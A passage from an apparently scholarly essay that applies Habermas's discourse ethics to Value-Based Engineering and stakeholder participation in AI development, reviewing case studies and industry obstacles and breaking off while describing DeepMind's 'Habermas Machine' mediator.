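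Winkler's criticism of VSD contains a good argument for Scheler's side. People might value the privacy of their location because they want to stalk someone or steal without getting caught. If a value is whatever stakeholders consider important, engineers have no basis for rejecting such a wish. Winkler thinks engineers need a moral theory to distinguish good values from mere preferences. Discourse ethics could also be that theory, because in a discourse the stalker would have to justify his rule to the person he wants to follow, and she would have good reason to reject it.

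VBE's duty ethics question is also hard to reconcile with Habermas. Participants consider which values are so important, in terms of their personal maxims, that they would want a universal law to protect them. This is Kant's solitary test, which discourse ethics was meant to replace. The third ranking criterion has the company's leaders apply the same test. Winkler recognizes the danger, citing Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust who claimed to have lived by Kant's principle. Winkler proposes training people in moral reasoning, which would help, but a well-trained manager may still not know how a rule would affect a customer he has never met.

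VBE collects maxims from many people, which makes it less likely that one person's blind spot will decide the outcome. But the laws these people want may contradict each other. One customer might want a law that nobody may follow her around a shop, and another a law that shops must look out for frail visitors. They would have to talk to each other to find out whether one rule could satisfy both.

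Spiekermann and Winkler name both Scheler's theory and discourse ethics among the roots of VBE. The best reason to combine them is that Scheler's approach helps people discover values, while Habermas's helps them justify rules. Participants who test a norm with U can consider only effects that someone has noticed, and people often feel that something is wrong before they can explain it. A Value Lead could use the three questions to collect such feelings, treat each answer as a claim that anyone may dispute, and then help the group draft rules and test them with U.

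This seems workable, and a project team wouldn't have to decide whether values exist independently of us. But VBE would have to treat Scheler's hierarchy as one argument among others, which Scheler would hardly have accepted. It would also have to take the final say on moral questions away from management, which is likely to be the greater obstacle in a company.

The Value Lead would also have to keep "lower" values on the list. Scheler ranks convenience low, but a customer who can't stand for long may be unable to shop at all without a convenient way to reach an assistant.

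### Tracking older customers in a shop

The fashion shop's location system is a good test of such a combination. The students who visited the shop got the impression from conversations that older customers cared less about privacy once they received help in exchange for their location, but the customers didn't formally rank anything. Spiekermann and Winkler expect data protection law and similar commitments to move privacy back up in the final ranking. The law may well protect the customers, but the shop can't learn from it what they would have agreed to in a discussion.

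In a pragmatic discourse, participants would first consider whether the shop needs to track anyone. Spiekermann and Winkler imagine an app with a big green button that summons an assistant. The app could send the customer's location only when she presses the button, or the shop could put call buttons on the walls. Either way, the shop would need enough staff to answer. Much of the conflict might disappear at this point, because constant tracking adds little to the help people receive. If the shop also wants to know which shelves customers walk past, it has a second purpose, which it should disclose.

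In an ethical discourse, the customers would discuss what they mean by helpfulness. For some it may mean quick access to an assistant, and for others finding their own way around the shop. A customer who enjoys looking for a coat by herself might find it patronizing if an assistant turned up unasked. The group could still conclude that help matters more to them than privacy. This would be a good answer for them in a fashion shop, but they might feel differently in a pharmacy.

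The moral question is whether the shop may track people who don't share this preference. One of Yetim's options is to offer different versions, with tracking only for those who want it. But customers who refuse tracking might have to wait longer for help, and the system would also affect the assistants. Participants therefore need a rule that all these people could accept. The table compares two candidate rules, assuming that every shop follows them.

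| Person | Rule A: Shops may track all older customers in order to offer help | Rule B: Shops may locate a customer only when she calls for help, must then delete the location, and must serve everyone else equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who wants help | Gets it, but shops can record all her movements | Gets it by pressing a button |
| Customer who wants to be left alone | Has no untracked shop to go to | Nobody tracks her |
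| Customer without a smartphone | May wait while staff serve app users | Can insist on equal service |
| Shop assistant | The shop may time every response | The shop may still time every response |
| Shop owner | Gains data for marketing | Loses the data and may need more staff |

Rule A would almost certainly fail U, because the customer who wants to be left alone has a strong reason to reject it. The others can't answer her by saying that most customers would gladly exchange their location for help, because customers may make that exchange only for themselves.

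Rule B is better, but the assistants could still object that the app lets their employer time them. The group might then bar shops from using response times to discipline staff. The owner's losses count too. If the owner showed that small shops couldn't afford the extra staff, the others would have to take this seriously and perhaps relax the demand for equally fast service. A complaint about lost marketing data would carry less weight, since the customers have no reason to provide that data for free. Rule B might pass with these changes, but only the people concerned could establish that.

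### When people can't agree

Discussions often end without agreement, and Habermas doesn't expect them to continue forever. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he allows bargaining when a matter affects people's interests in different ways and no solution is equally good for all. A compromise is acceptable on three conditions: everyone does better than they would without it, nobody benefits without contributing, and nobody has to contribute more than they get back. The parties should also have an equal chance to influence each other. Since their power is rarely equal, they need bargaining rules that everyone could accept in a discourse.

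The owner and the assistants might bargain in this way over how many calls an assistant should answer per hour. Assistants with a strong works council or union could delay the system until they got a reasonable limit. Older customers have much less power, because each can only threaten to shop elsewhere. A fair procedure might give a consumer association the right to block the launch, which goes well beyond what VBE requires.

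Habermas also accepts majority decisions. He regards a vote as a pause in a discussion, made necessary by the pressure to decide. The minority can go along with the result because it may still try to persuade the majority to change it. For this to work, people must exchange reasons before they vote, and the decision must be reversible. The customers and staff could vote for a three-month trial of the green button and then meet again. They couldn't sensibly vote to sell the movement data, because a later vote wouldn't get it back.

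A vote is easiest to defend when neither side has more reasons to offer, as may be the case in Kozlovski's comparison of the two reactors. Value dams could also help. Before voting, participants could agree to postpone any feature that a certain share of them still strongly oppose after hearing the arguments. They would set this threshold themselves, which would answer Yetim's question about who decides it.

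Neither a bargain nor a vote can justify a moral rule, so the group may end up without a rule on whether shops may track people who haven't asked for help. The shop must still decide whether to use the system, and Habermas's principles don't include a default for this situation. Without the system, some customers will wait longer for an assistant. Dropping it, which VBE allows for, still seems the better choice here, because the shop can help its customers without following them.

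## What value-based engineering projects did and found

The published projects give good evidence that VBE makes people think of more values, but very little evidence about dialogue among the people affected. In the best-documented project, on telemedicine, students imagined what patients and doctors would say. The method's developers also evaluated most of the projects themselves.

| Project | Whose views it used | What the reports cover | Who reported the results |
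|---|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine start-up | Students imagining the stakeholders, and the chief executive | Values listed and ranked | The method's developers |
| Experiments with three products | 71 students | Values and ideas listed | One of the developers and a colleague |
| UNICEF's Yoma platform | Not stated | An executive's opinion of the method | The method's developers |
| AI assistant for an education provider | Workshop participants, number not stated | Trust and acceptance | The consultancy that ran the workshops |
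| Career-counselling chatbot | Researchers reading conversations | Faults in the chatbot's answers | Researchers, including one of the developers |

### Students in place of patients

The telemedicine start-up planned to let patients talk by video to a doctor, who would make a first diagnosis and refer them to a specialist from a database of doctors whom other doctors had recommended. Spiekermann-Hoff, Winkler and Bednar (2019), in *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, describe how the company worked with their institute in Vienna from mid-2018 to early 2019. (Spiekermann-Hoff is Sarah Spiekermann, who developed VBE.) The chief executive presented the business plan to a master's class in innovation management. Eighteen pairs of students then answered VBE's three ethical questions in an online questionnaire, supervised by two value experts.

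The students found problems that the business plan had missed. Doctors might recommend their friends, or take money for a recommendation. People with little money might learn of an excellent specialist but be unable to pay. Video calls could make doctors treat patients in a "robotic" way. The students also saw benefits, such as an anonymous chat for people afraid of being HIV positive.

The business plan had listed 12 values. The value experts extracted 93 from the students' answers. These values formed 14 clusters around the core values of trust, equality, efficiency, privacy, honesty, accuracy, knowledge, comfort, reliability, help, fairness, patience, safety and empathy.

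Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues acknowledge that the students were not the "real" stakeholders, and they list people the company should consult, including chronically ill patients, insurers, and doctors who prefer to see patients in person. But in their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler call the participants "stakeholder representatives", and a reader could easily miss that no patients took part. The "stakeholder" who worried that patients might lie to get a sick note must have been a student.

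The students belonged to one of the 20 stakeholder groups in that article, students who might want a sick note, which may be why the abuse of sick notes came up under both trust and honesty. They probably had no experience of being a specialist whom colleagues leave out of a database.

The case therefore fails Habermas's condition of inclusion. It doesn't meet his conditions for dialogue either, because the questionnaire didn't require the pairs to answer each other's objections. The case can show what a group of educated young people thinks of when prompted, but not whether patients and doctors could agree.

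### The chief executive's ranking

The researchers ranked the values with the chief executive by moving pictures of the 14 clusters around on a table. He said that making money wasn't his highest priority, and he put equality first because he thought everyone should have access to a good specialist. Empathy, fairness and efficiency ranked lowest.

For both empathy and fairness, the value experts had recorded only ways the platform could do harm. A patient who feared losing personal contact with her doctor would have had strong reason to object to this ranking. But no stakeholder representatives were there to give the "true consent" that VBE recommends.

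Patients also had a stake in the choice between the two leading strategies. The researchers recommended a platform on which doctors would help each other with difficult diagnoses, which meant storing patients' data and sharing it among doctors. The chief executive's strategy kept data storage to a minimum. Some patients would probably have preferred his plan for that reason, and others might have accepted the sharing for a better diagnosis. The researchers couldn't tell from their training in ethics which patients would accept it.

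The chief executive was less open to criticism of the business idea. The researchers briefed him a year into his project, and according to Spiekermann and Winkler he "did not want to hear" that competition and distrust among doctors could undermine it. He spent another year talking to doctors' associations, but they declined to cooperate, and he gave up the idea of ranking doctors. The students' warning seems to have been right, although Spiekermann and Winkler don't report the associations' reasons.

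The associations could stop the ranking because the company needed doctors to supply the recommendations. Patients had no comparable power, but a fair dialogue would still have had to give weight to their objections.

In their 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler conclude from this case that managers are less willing to change a product's mission once they have fixed its business purpose, and they advise companies to start VBE as early as possible. This is sensible, but an early start helps only if the company lets stakeholders question the purpose. The chief executive already had a purpose when he first met the students, as most founders would.

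### Why the telemedicine figures differ

Spiekermann and Winkler give different figures for the same platform in two articles. They reported 214 negative and 253 positive value effects in 2020, and 54 "unique" value violations and 63 positive values in 2022. They don't explain the difference, but they were probably counting different things.

The larger figures seem to include every effect the students described, so a data leak mentioned by ten pairs would be counted ten times. That comes to about 26 effects per pair, which is plausible for such a questionnaire. The smaller figures seem to include each kind of value only once.

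The 93 values in the 2019 working paper are compatible with this reading, even though 54 and 63 add up to 117, because some values belong on both lists. Privacy is on both because the platform could leak health data or let shy patients remain anonymous. The totals also depend on how strictly the coders merge similar words, and the 93 include both "self-care" and "self-caring". Similarly, the number of stakeholders depends on how broadly they are grouped. The working paper lists only nine, in broader groups such as "patients" and "society at large".

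None of these figures measures agreement. A team could collect 467 effects from people who disagree about all of them.

### Experiments with a teddy bear and a courier app

The telemedicine students were also part of a larger study of 71 master's students in information systems. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, examined what each of the three ethical questions contributes. Twenty-four students analysed a fictitious smart teddy bear, and 12 analysed a fictitious app for bicycle food couriers. These students worked alone, while the other 35 worked in pairs on the telemedicine platform.

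The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. The utilitarian question led to 583 of these, the virtue question to 386 and the duty question to 295. Asking more than one question is useful because different questions led to different kinds of ideas. The utilitarian question often brought up familiar values such as health and privacy, while the virtue question drew attention to less obvious effects, for example that a child might lose courage because a digital companion is always there.

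Spiekermann and Winkler reported in 2022 that "each stakeholder" identified 16 to 19 values on average across three case studies. They cite Bednar and Spiekermann's research for these figures, so the stakeholders were also students.

No courier, parent or child took part, which probably affected how the students judged the effects they found. For instance, they thought constant use of a time-sensitive app could make couriers more reliable, and counted this as a virtue. A courier might describe the same effect as pressure to ride through red lights. The students listed the value, but no courier was there to dispute whether it was a benefit.

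*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compares the ethical questions with ordinary product planning. The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation management and drew up a product roadmap, a plan of features based on technical developments and competitors. After another six hours on the ethical theories, they answered the three questions, which led to more than three times as many value ideas as the roadmap. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that VBE detected ten times as many harms as ordinary approaches.

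The comparison is biased towards VBE, however. For the roadmap, students were asked for product characteristics, technical capabilities and competitors. For the ethical task, they were asked for harms and benefits and told to name the values behind them, which would lead them to list more values. They also did the ethical task second, when they already knew the product. Bednar and Spiekermann excluded ideas that a student repeated, but this doesn't remove the advantage of extra time and practice.

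A fairer test would give another group the same amount of time and ask it to identify harms and benefits without teaching it any ethical theory. The experiment still supports the more modest conclusion that a company making only a roadmap will probably overlook harms it could have found by asking about them.

### What the students overlooked

About half of the students' value ideas concerned the well-being of individuals, and only 10.5% concerned purely social values such as equality or human contact. The natural environment hardly came up. Bednar and Spiekermann write that only the courier app prompted an environmental value, because bicycles might replace cars, but their appendix also records environmental protection for a quarter of the students who analysed the teddy bear. Nobody raised it for the telemedicine platform. They call the result "meager" and point out that students could have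 mentioned electronic waste or emissions from AI.

This matters for inclusion because VBE counts nature and future generations as indirect stakeholders, and three broad questions evidently don't guarantee that anyone will think of them. IEEE 7000's ranking criteria mention the environment, but the team applies them only after it has formed the clusters. A project would do better to invite someone at the start whose task is to speak for the environment.

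Bednar and Spiekermann concede that they don't know what experienced professionals, or people from less individualistic cultures, would have listed. Parents and couriers might also have balanced individual and social concerns differently.

### Yoma and msg Plaut

Two other projects involved organizations that were building a system. Yoma is a UNICEF-supported digital platform where young people can find training and work. In their 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler report that Yoma's chief technology officer expected VBE to make an "80–85% change" to the way people design a system. He said he would "definitely use it again", especially because he thought it encouraged value for stakeholders instead of a "founder-mentality".

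This is encouraging, since people seldom want to repeat a method they find burdensome. But the 80% figure is one executive's impression, given to Spiekermann in a 2021 debriefing interview. It has no baseline, and it refers to how people design a system, not to the share of Yoma's features that changed. Spiekermann and Winkler don't say which young people took part, if any did, or what happened to their objections.

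The Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut applied IEEE 7000 to administrative software with an AI assistant, which it is developing with a client it describes as Austria's largest private education provider. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering, says that a series of workshops identified risks early, ensured that users accepted the system, and built trust, including with the works council. The client valued the workshops as a place to talk openly about worries and wishes.

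The works council makes this case more promising than the others. Employees elect it, so it has an authority to speak for them that an invited individual lacks. Austrian law also gives works councils a say over some systems that process employees' data, which makes it harder for a company to ignore their objections. But the council doesn't represent the apprentices and job-seekers the client trains, and Schröder doesn't say whether any of them attended.

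"Acceptance" is also ambiguous, because the staff may have been convinced by good reasons or may have concluded that the assistant was coming anyway. In Habermas's terms, workshops that aim only to win users over are strategic action. Schröder says that the standard helps people examine even a project's business model critically, which suggests a more open discussion. An example of an objection and how the design changed in response would make this easier to judge, but she gives none. IEEE publishes the standard and msg Plaut sells projects that use it, so both also have an interest in a favourable account.

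### The career-counselling chatbot

A European public employment service launched a career-counselling chatbot based on ChatGPT in early 2024. Users soon complained about false information and biased answers, and critics argued that career counselling was too sensitive for an adapted commercial product. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, including Spiekermann, 2025) applied VBE's concepts to the chatbot's conversations after the launch.

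The researchers had 16,908 chatbot sessions from February and March 2024. They kept the 1,863 that were in the main language, contained more than one message, and hadn't begun with a ready-made question or been restarted. From these, they selected 187 in which people had disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness, a disability or money problems. Three coders and the lead researcher then examined the chatbot's 593 answers in these conversations for departures from nine values.

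They identified 32 types of fault. Problems with attentiveness were the most common, at 25.8% of cases, and problems with clarity the least common, at about 6%. The chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach. It recommended that an overweight person become a dietician, and assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman.

Unlike the students' lists, these results come from people using a real system. Engineers can also use them directly, for example by checking whether a wrong address came from the language model or from an outside database. The percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots, because this one ran on GPT-3.5, which was already outdated when the study appeared.

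Five researchers familiar with IEEE 7000 drew up the initial list of values from sample conversations, and the coders, not the users, judged which answers were at fault. The coders considered "Dear Sir" too formal, for example, but an older job-seeker might have found it respectful. The selection also excluded anyone who wrote in another language, although the full records contained more than fifty languages and the researchers counted migrant status among the sensitive disclosures. It probably left out some of the migrants who most needed help.

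Motnikar and colleagues also broke down the public's main complaint about the chatbot, gender bias, into problems of prudence, helpfulness, courtesy and coherence. This may help a programmer find the cause. But a woman whom the chatbot steers away from engineering is complaining that it treats her unjustly, which is a moral claim in Habermas's sense and a much stronger charge than imprudence. She should have a chance to say whether the new description still covers her objection.

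The critics had also asked whether such a chatbot should give career advice at all. Analysing its answers can't settle that question, but the service could have invited job-seekers and human counsellors to discuss it, using the list of faults as evidence.

### Measuring agreement

Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) acknowledge that the success of a VBE project is hard to measure because people perceive values differently. They recommend collecting people's accounts of their experiences. They also suggest measuring a company's "ethical maturity" by how many core value clusters its design addresses. They regard the Value Register as objective proof that engineers intended to do good.

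Such a record could show that a company had worked carefully and with good intentions, but not that the people affected approved. The telemedicine team could have completed a thorough register without asking any patients. If companies used the number of clusters as a score, they would have more reason to collect values than to settle disagreements about them.

A further weakness is that the method's developers helped evaluate it. They chose the tasks, coded the answers or supervised the coding, and conducted the interview about Yoma. People who believe in a method may unintentionally design tests that suit it, as the comparison with product roadmaps suggests. There is no reason to suspect the developers of hiding failures, since they have reported unwelcome results, including the chief executive's resistance and the neglect of the environment.

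An independent team could test the dialogue itself with fairly simple measures. It could give the telemedicine case to patients and doctors and compare their concerns with the students' list. After the ranking, it could ask each participant in confidence whether they accept the result and felt free to refuse it. It could trace every objection through to the final requirements and check whether patients' objections changed the design as often as managers' did.

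## Obstacles to stakeholder dialogue in companies that build AI

The organizations in the VBE projects had agreed to try an ethical method, so their experience can't show how companies usually treat stakeholders. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared ordinary practice with official guidance. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of these organizations wanted stakeholder involvement to shift some decision-making power towards the people affected.

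Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Respondents answered most questions about one system they had worked on, so that they would report what had happened rather than what they thought should happen. Ninety-nine came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most were men living in Europe, and 78% had worked on AI for three years or less. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary development teams than about the leaders of large AI labs.

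### Whom developers involve, and why

Among respondents, 58% had involved typical end users, and 23% had involved outside experts in the field where people would use the system. Although 28% expected their system to affect the general public, only 4% had involved the public. 32% expected their system to affect people who wouldn't use it, but 11% had involved such people.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence because the numbers are so small. Based on the percentages, three of the 37 respondents who expected to affect the public had involved it, compared with two of the other 93, so expected effects may make some difference. More importantly, 34 of those 37 developers hadn't involved the public at all.

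The most common reason respondents gave for involving anyone was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), and 48% wanted to make the system easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say in the system. Legal requirements were cited by 28%, who on average ranked them second in importance among their reasons.

Developers mostly asked outsiders to test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). In Habermas's terms, these are pragmatic discussions, in which management has chosen the goal and users help find the means. It is reasonable to ask an admissions officer where a button should go, but a usability test gives nobody a chance to ask whether the system should score applicants at all.

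Eight of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders want can conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it can conflict with what managers or colleagues personally believe about the product. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad publicity. In the survey, 23% of respondents named their company's attitude as a barrier. Management in the groupware project similarly didn't favour participatory design.

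### What has changed since 2021

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, found from 12 interviews that organizations often let stakeholders discuss how to use AI, but not whether to use it. The same group's larger review, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), examined 80 published projects that used participatory methods. All 80 let stakeholders influence the user interface. Eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. This is partly because the reviewers selected AI projects, and a project whose participants had rejected AI would be unlikely to count as one. Only three of the 12 interviewees worked in industry, so the review is indirect evidence about companies.

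For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most favoured public participation but could seldom describe a project in which they had used it. They said it was expensive and that nobody in the company was clearly responsible for it. They also worried that companies would use it for public relations. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. An interviewee in Kallina and colleagues' later study described similar pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

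*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the newest overview, reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found little evidence that companies involved users in work on the ethics of AI before 2022. Studies since 2023 describe users helping to test and audit systems, and deliberately trying to make them fail. This is an improvement, but companies still reach users mostly through user researchers, and usually after settling the main features, so the older findings about purpose largely hold.

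Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so nobody has compared most of the remedies below with an alternative. These are either proposals or practices that somebody has found helpful.

### People the company never meets

Ajmani and colleagues interviewed secondary stakeholders, including a volunteer moderator of an online community who knew that developers were training language models on its content. She could leave the community or put up with the training. A paid content moderator had agreed to a job described as "slightly challenging" and then had to watch gruesome videos from the war in her home country.

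A mental health specialist who labels therapy sessions for an AI company was much happier with her work. She knows what the work is for and can refuse any session she finds too distressing. Her consent comes closer to what Habermas means by a right to say no, because she can refuse again whenever the task changes.

Developers in the study often wanted to do better but didn't know how. One researcher, who trains models on public datasets, said she couldn't ask everyone whose writing the datasets contain. She published articles explaining language models to the public, but couldn't know whether those writers saw them.

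### Obstacles that money and planning could reduce

Many software teams work in sprints, short cycles that each end in a working version. People who check a system for bias or privacy problems usually have to fit into the product team's schedule, and Deng and colleagues report that this often leaves time only for superficial checks. Such a schedule breaches the condition that participants have enough time. For example, a patients' association that meets once a month can't consult its members within a two-week sprint.

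Customers can also make dialogue harder. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026) draw on their experience at the engineering company ABB. They say industrial customers disliked a development process that kept returning to earlier steps, because they couldn't predict its length or cost. Suppliers therefore adopted processes that at least look linear, which leave little room for reopening an agreement.

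In *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer propose fitting IEEE 7000 into short cycles. They add an ethical review to the cycle and change how teams describe planned features. Teams often use a "user story", which states who wants to do what and for what benefit. In the proposal, the story also states which values the feature promotes or reduces. At the university, a story might read: "As an admissions officer, I want to sort letters by score so that I save time and that consistency is promoted, accepting that applicants' privacy is reduced."

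This forces the team to write down what it is giving up, but the applicants would still have to see the story and be able to reject it. The scheme is based on the literature and its designers' experience, and they don't report trying it in a company.

A company could also separate questions it can settle quickly from those that need longer discussion. It can test a button within a sprint, but before the sprints begin it should discuss whether to score letters. For questions that come up later, it could recruit and brief a standing panel in advance. As one of Groves and colleagues' interviewees put it, "you actually have to invest before you need something from people". Planning can only help so much, because the deadline may depend on a competitor's launch.

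Recruiting outsiders depends mostly on money. Deng and colleagues describe attempts to involve outside experts that failed because the budget was too small or the timetables didn't match. Companies also struggle to find people from marginalized groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Many recruit whoever is easy to reach. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, and one interviewee from industry described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Recruiting this way breaches the condition that everyone affected can take part.

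Some projects consult stand-ins instead of the stakeholders themselves. One asked educators to imagine that they were the children who would use the system. Developers are also poor stand-ins for the public. According to a survey that Deng and colleagues cite, the American public gives more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners do.

Intermediaries are a better solution. A researcher in Ajmani and colleagues' study was building AI tools for farmers who feared the tools would disrupt their way of working. He brought in agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers, to mediate, and this helped him engage with the farmers. This is only one person's account, but the idea would transfer well. A company could pay a dyslexia association to find workshop applicants, and would never need to keep a list of who has dyslexia.

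Outsiders may not know what a model does, and many developers have never worked with community groups. Developers may not understand their own tools either. One study in Deng and colleagues' review found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant. A briefing from such a team would not meet the condition of adequate information, even if everyone on the team were honest.

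Training would help developers. Researchers have also worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, a tool that helps developers identify possible harms while they are still prototyping. Farsight may prepare a team for dialogue with stakeholders, but it can't replace that dialogue.

An activist in Ajmani and colleagues' study strongly supports teaching people about AI, but she worries that the push for it may shift responsibility onto them. She says nobody expects people to fully understand their kitchen appliances, because regulators and companies are responsible for making the appliances safe. Discourse ethics requires more of people than buying an appliance does, because they have to judge a rule. But a rejected applicant can judge the scoring of letters without knowing how a neural network works. The applicant needs to know how often the score is wrong, for whom, and who can correct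 it. Groves and colleagues' interviewees likewise found that people gave clearer feedback on a specific product than on AI in general.

Even a good workshop achieves little if its results never reach the product plan. Nearly half of the people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said their main challenge was getting coworkers to act on what stakeholders had told them. One cause is that managers judge teams by targets that don't mention stakeholders. Failing to act on the results breaches the requirement that the company commit itself to doing so.

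Zimmermann and colleagues propose adding ethical requirements to the product backlog, the list of work from which a team plans its sprints. Some companies already use customer service complaints in their audits, and some have made documentation part of employees' performance targets. A company could combine these practices by assigning each objection to a named person who must answer it by a set date, and by counting the answers towards that person's targets. An objection to the whole product doesn't fit in a backlog, which lists things to build, so it has to go to someone who can cancel the product.

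### Obstacles that come from the product or the market

None of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described choosing a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said their own or a client's management had imposed it. The chief executive in the telemedicine case also had his business plan before anyone was consulted about values. Consulting people earlier would take little effort, but a company that sells letter-scoring software has a strong reason not to ask whether anyone should score letters. If it doesn't ask, people are not free to question whatever they think relevant.

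Kallina and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to complete an impact assessment at the very start and report how they agreed on the system's purpose with affected communities. The survey indicates that regulation clearly brings in lawyers, but it is less certain that it brings in the people affected. In regulated industries, 59% of developers had involved their legal or compliance team, compared with 29% elsewhere. For affected people who don't use the system, the figures were 17% and 5%, a difference that was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

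People consulted about a system can change its purpose if the developers let them. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes the development of Wikinsert, a tool for Wikipedia. Participants rejected automation and wanted software that would assist them instead, and the developers avoided building features they did not want. The study had few users, and Wikipedia's volunteers already govern much of their own work, which employees and customers seldom do.

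People who were not consulted about a project sometimes stop it by resisting. *To Build or Not to Build* (Ajmani et al., 2026) lists technology workers' campaigns against their employers' contracts among the reasons for abandoning AI systems. Such a campaign would count as communicative action if it persuaded managers with reasons, but not if it simply put pressure on them.

Trade secrecy limits what a company tells the people it consults. Managers hesitate to show outsiders experimental features. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought that even publishing the details of a participatory method might give away intellectual property. In health care, privacy rules can also prevent developers from sharing data with the doctors who are supposed to advise them. Participants then lack adequate information, and more funding wouldn't fix this.

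Tan and Hoffmann describe how industrial companies share sensitive data through contracts between suppliers and customers, and through consortia such as Catena-X in the car industry. These arrangements work because everyone involved gains commercially and a contract protects their secrets. They would work badly in a stakeholder dialogue. For example, if a students' representative signs a confidentiality agreement, she can't tell other students what she has learned, so they can't give informed assent.

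The company could instead open its files to the participants' own expert, who would keep the code secret but could tell everyone how often the software misjudges dyslexic applicants. Some facts shouldn't be secret at all, such as a university's use of software to score applicants' letters.

General-purpose models raise a different difficulty, since their developers don't know all the uses in advance. OpenAI could hardly have consulted job-seekers about the employment service's career-counselling chatbot while designing GPT-3.5, because the chatbot didn't exist yet. The universalization principle (U) is hard to apply here because a developer can't invite the people affected by a use nobody has thought of.

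Talking about AI in general is a poor substitute for talking about a specific system. An interviewee in Groves and colleagues' study recalled a project in which members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI models. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't find it useful. Kallina and colleagues list consultation on such models among the open research questions, so there is no established method to recommend.

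The model's developer could reasonably discuss the uses it can foresee, and each company that builds a product on the model could consult the people that product affects. Both would have to reopen the discussion when new uses appear. The employment service, for instance, could have asked job-seekers and counsellors what a chatbot should do when someone mentions an illness.

Before collecting data, a developer could identify many of the people whose writing will train its model. Two of Ajmani and colleagues' interviewees suggested that platforms ask for consent by default and use only the data of people who agree. This is technically simple for a platform with registered users. But a platform that sells its users' data has little reason to offer the choice, and people may agree without reading the notice. A former data worker in the same study said that most of her colleagues skipped long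 consent forms because "time is money".

Companies that buy a model have the opposite problem. The employment service knew who its users were but didn't control how OpenAI had trained the model. Deng and colleagues report that developers know less about the training data of models trained elsewhere and have less control over it. If job-seekers asked which texts the chatbot had learned from, the service might be unable to answer, which would breach the condition of adequate information. If they found the chatbot's advice unjust, the service could change the chatbot's instructions, filter its answers or stop using it, but it couldn't retrain the original model. This limits how far the company can act on an agreement.

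Some leading firms now include requirements for responsible AI when they buy software. A contract could require the supplier to disclose known errors, pass on complaints and give notice before it changes the model. A national employment service may have enough bargaining power to get such terms, but a start-up will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. It can then only tell its stakeholders what it doesn't know about the model.

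### Conditions and workable approximations

| Condition | Usual breach | Workable approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected can take part | The company invites users and people it already knows | Paid places, filled through associations and other intermediaries |
| Enough time | A sprint or launch date ends the discussion | Moral questions discussed before development, and a standing panel for later ones |
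| Understandable information | Developers explain AI in general, or misunderstand their own tools | A briefing on one product's errors and effects, and training for developers |
| Access to relevant facts | The company keeps them secret | An expert chosen by participants, who can inspect confidential files |
| Freedom to question anything | Management has already fixed the purpose | A discussion of the purpose before the company commits money, with cancellation as an option |
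| Examination of foreseeable effects | The model's developer doesn't know its later uses | Consultation by the developer and by each company that builds on the model, reopened for new uses |
| Freedom to refuse | People must leave a platform or let it use their data | Consent by default, with a right to refuse new uses |
| Power to change the system | A supplier controls the model | Contract terms on errors, complaints and changes |
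| Commitment to act on the result | Objections never reach the product plan | A named person who must answer each objection by a set date |

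## Consultation at large scale and with the help of AI

A workshop seats perhaps twenty people, but a general-purpose AI model may affect people in almost every country. Consulting large numbers of people has usually been slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the 20-year process by which the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys after people objected that it might discriminate against the elderly. The organizers encouraged everyone affected to give their views, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the new algorithm, which weighs ten factors.

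No software company would wait that long, so AI developers have tried large surveys, online forums and AI mediators. Larger samples help with inclusion. A random sample of 1,000 applicants will almost certainly include members of a 1% minority that a panel of 20 would usually miss. But only about ten of the 1,000 will belong to that minority, and averaging the responses hides their objection unless somebody looks for it.

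### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it after Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The participants, usually in groups of five, spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
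2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predictions as if it were counting votes in an election, and kept the drafts that did best.
4. Participants ranked the remaining drafts themselves. Each then wrote a private critique of the winner.
5. The system drafted revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and selected among them in the same way.
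6. Participants ranked the revised statements and finally chose between the first winner and the new one.

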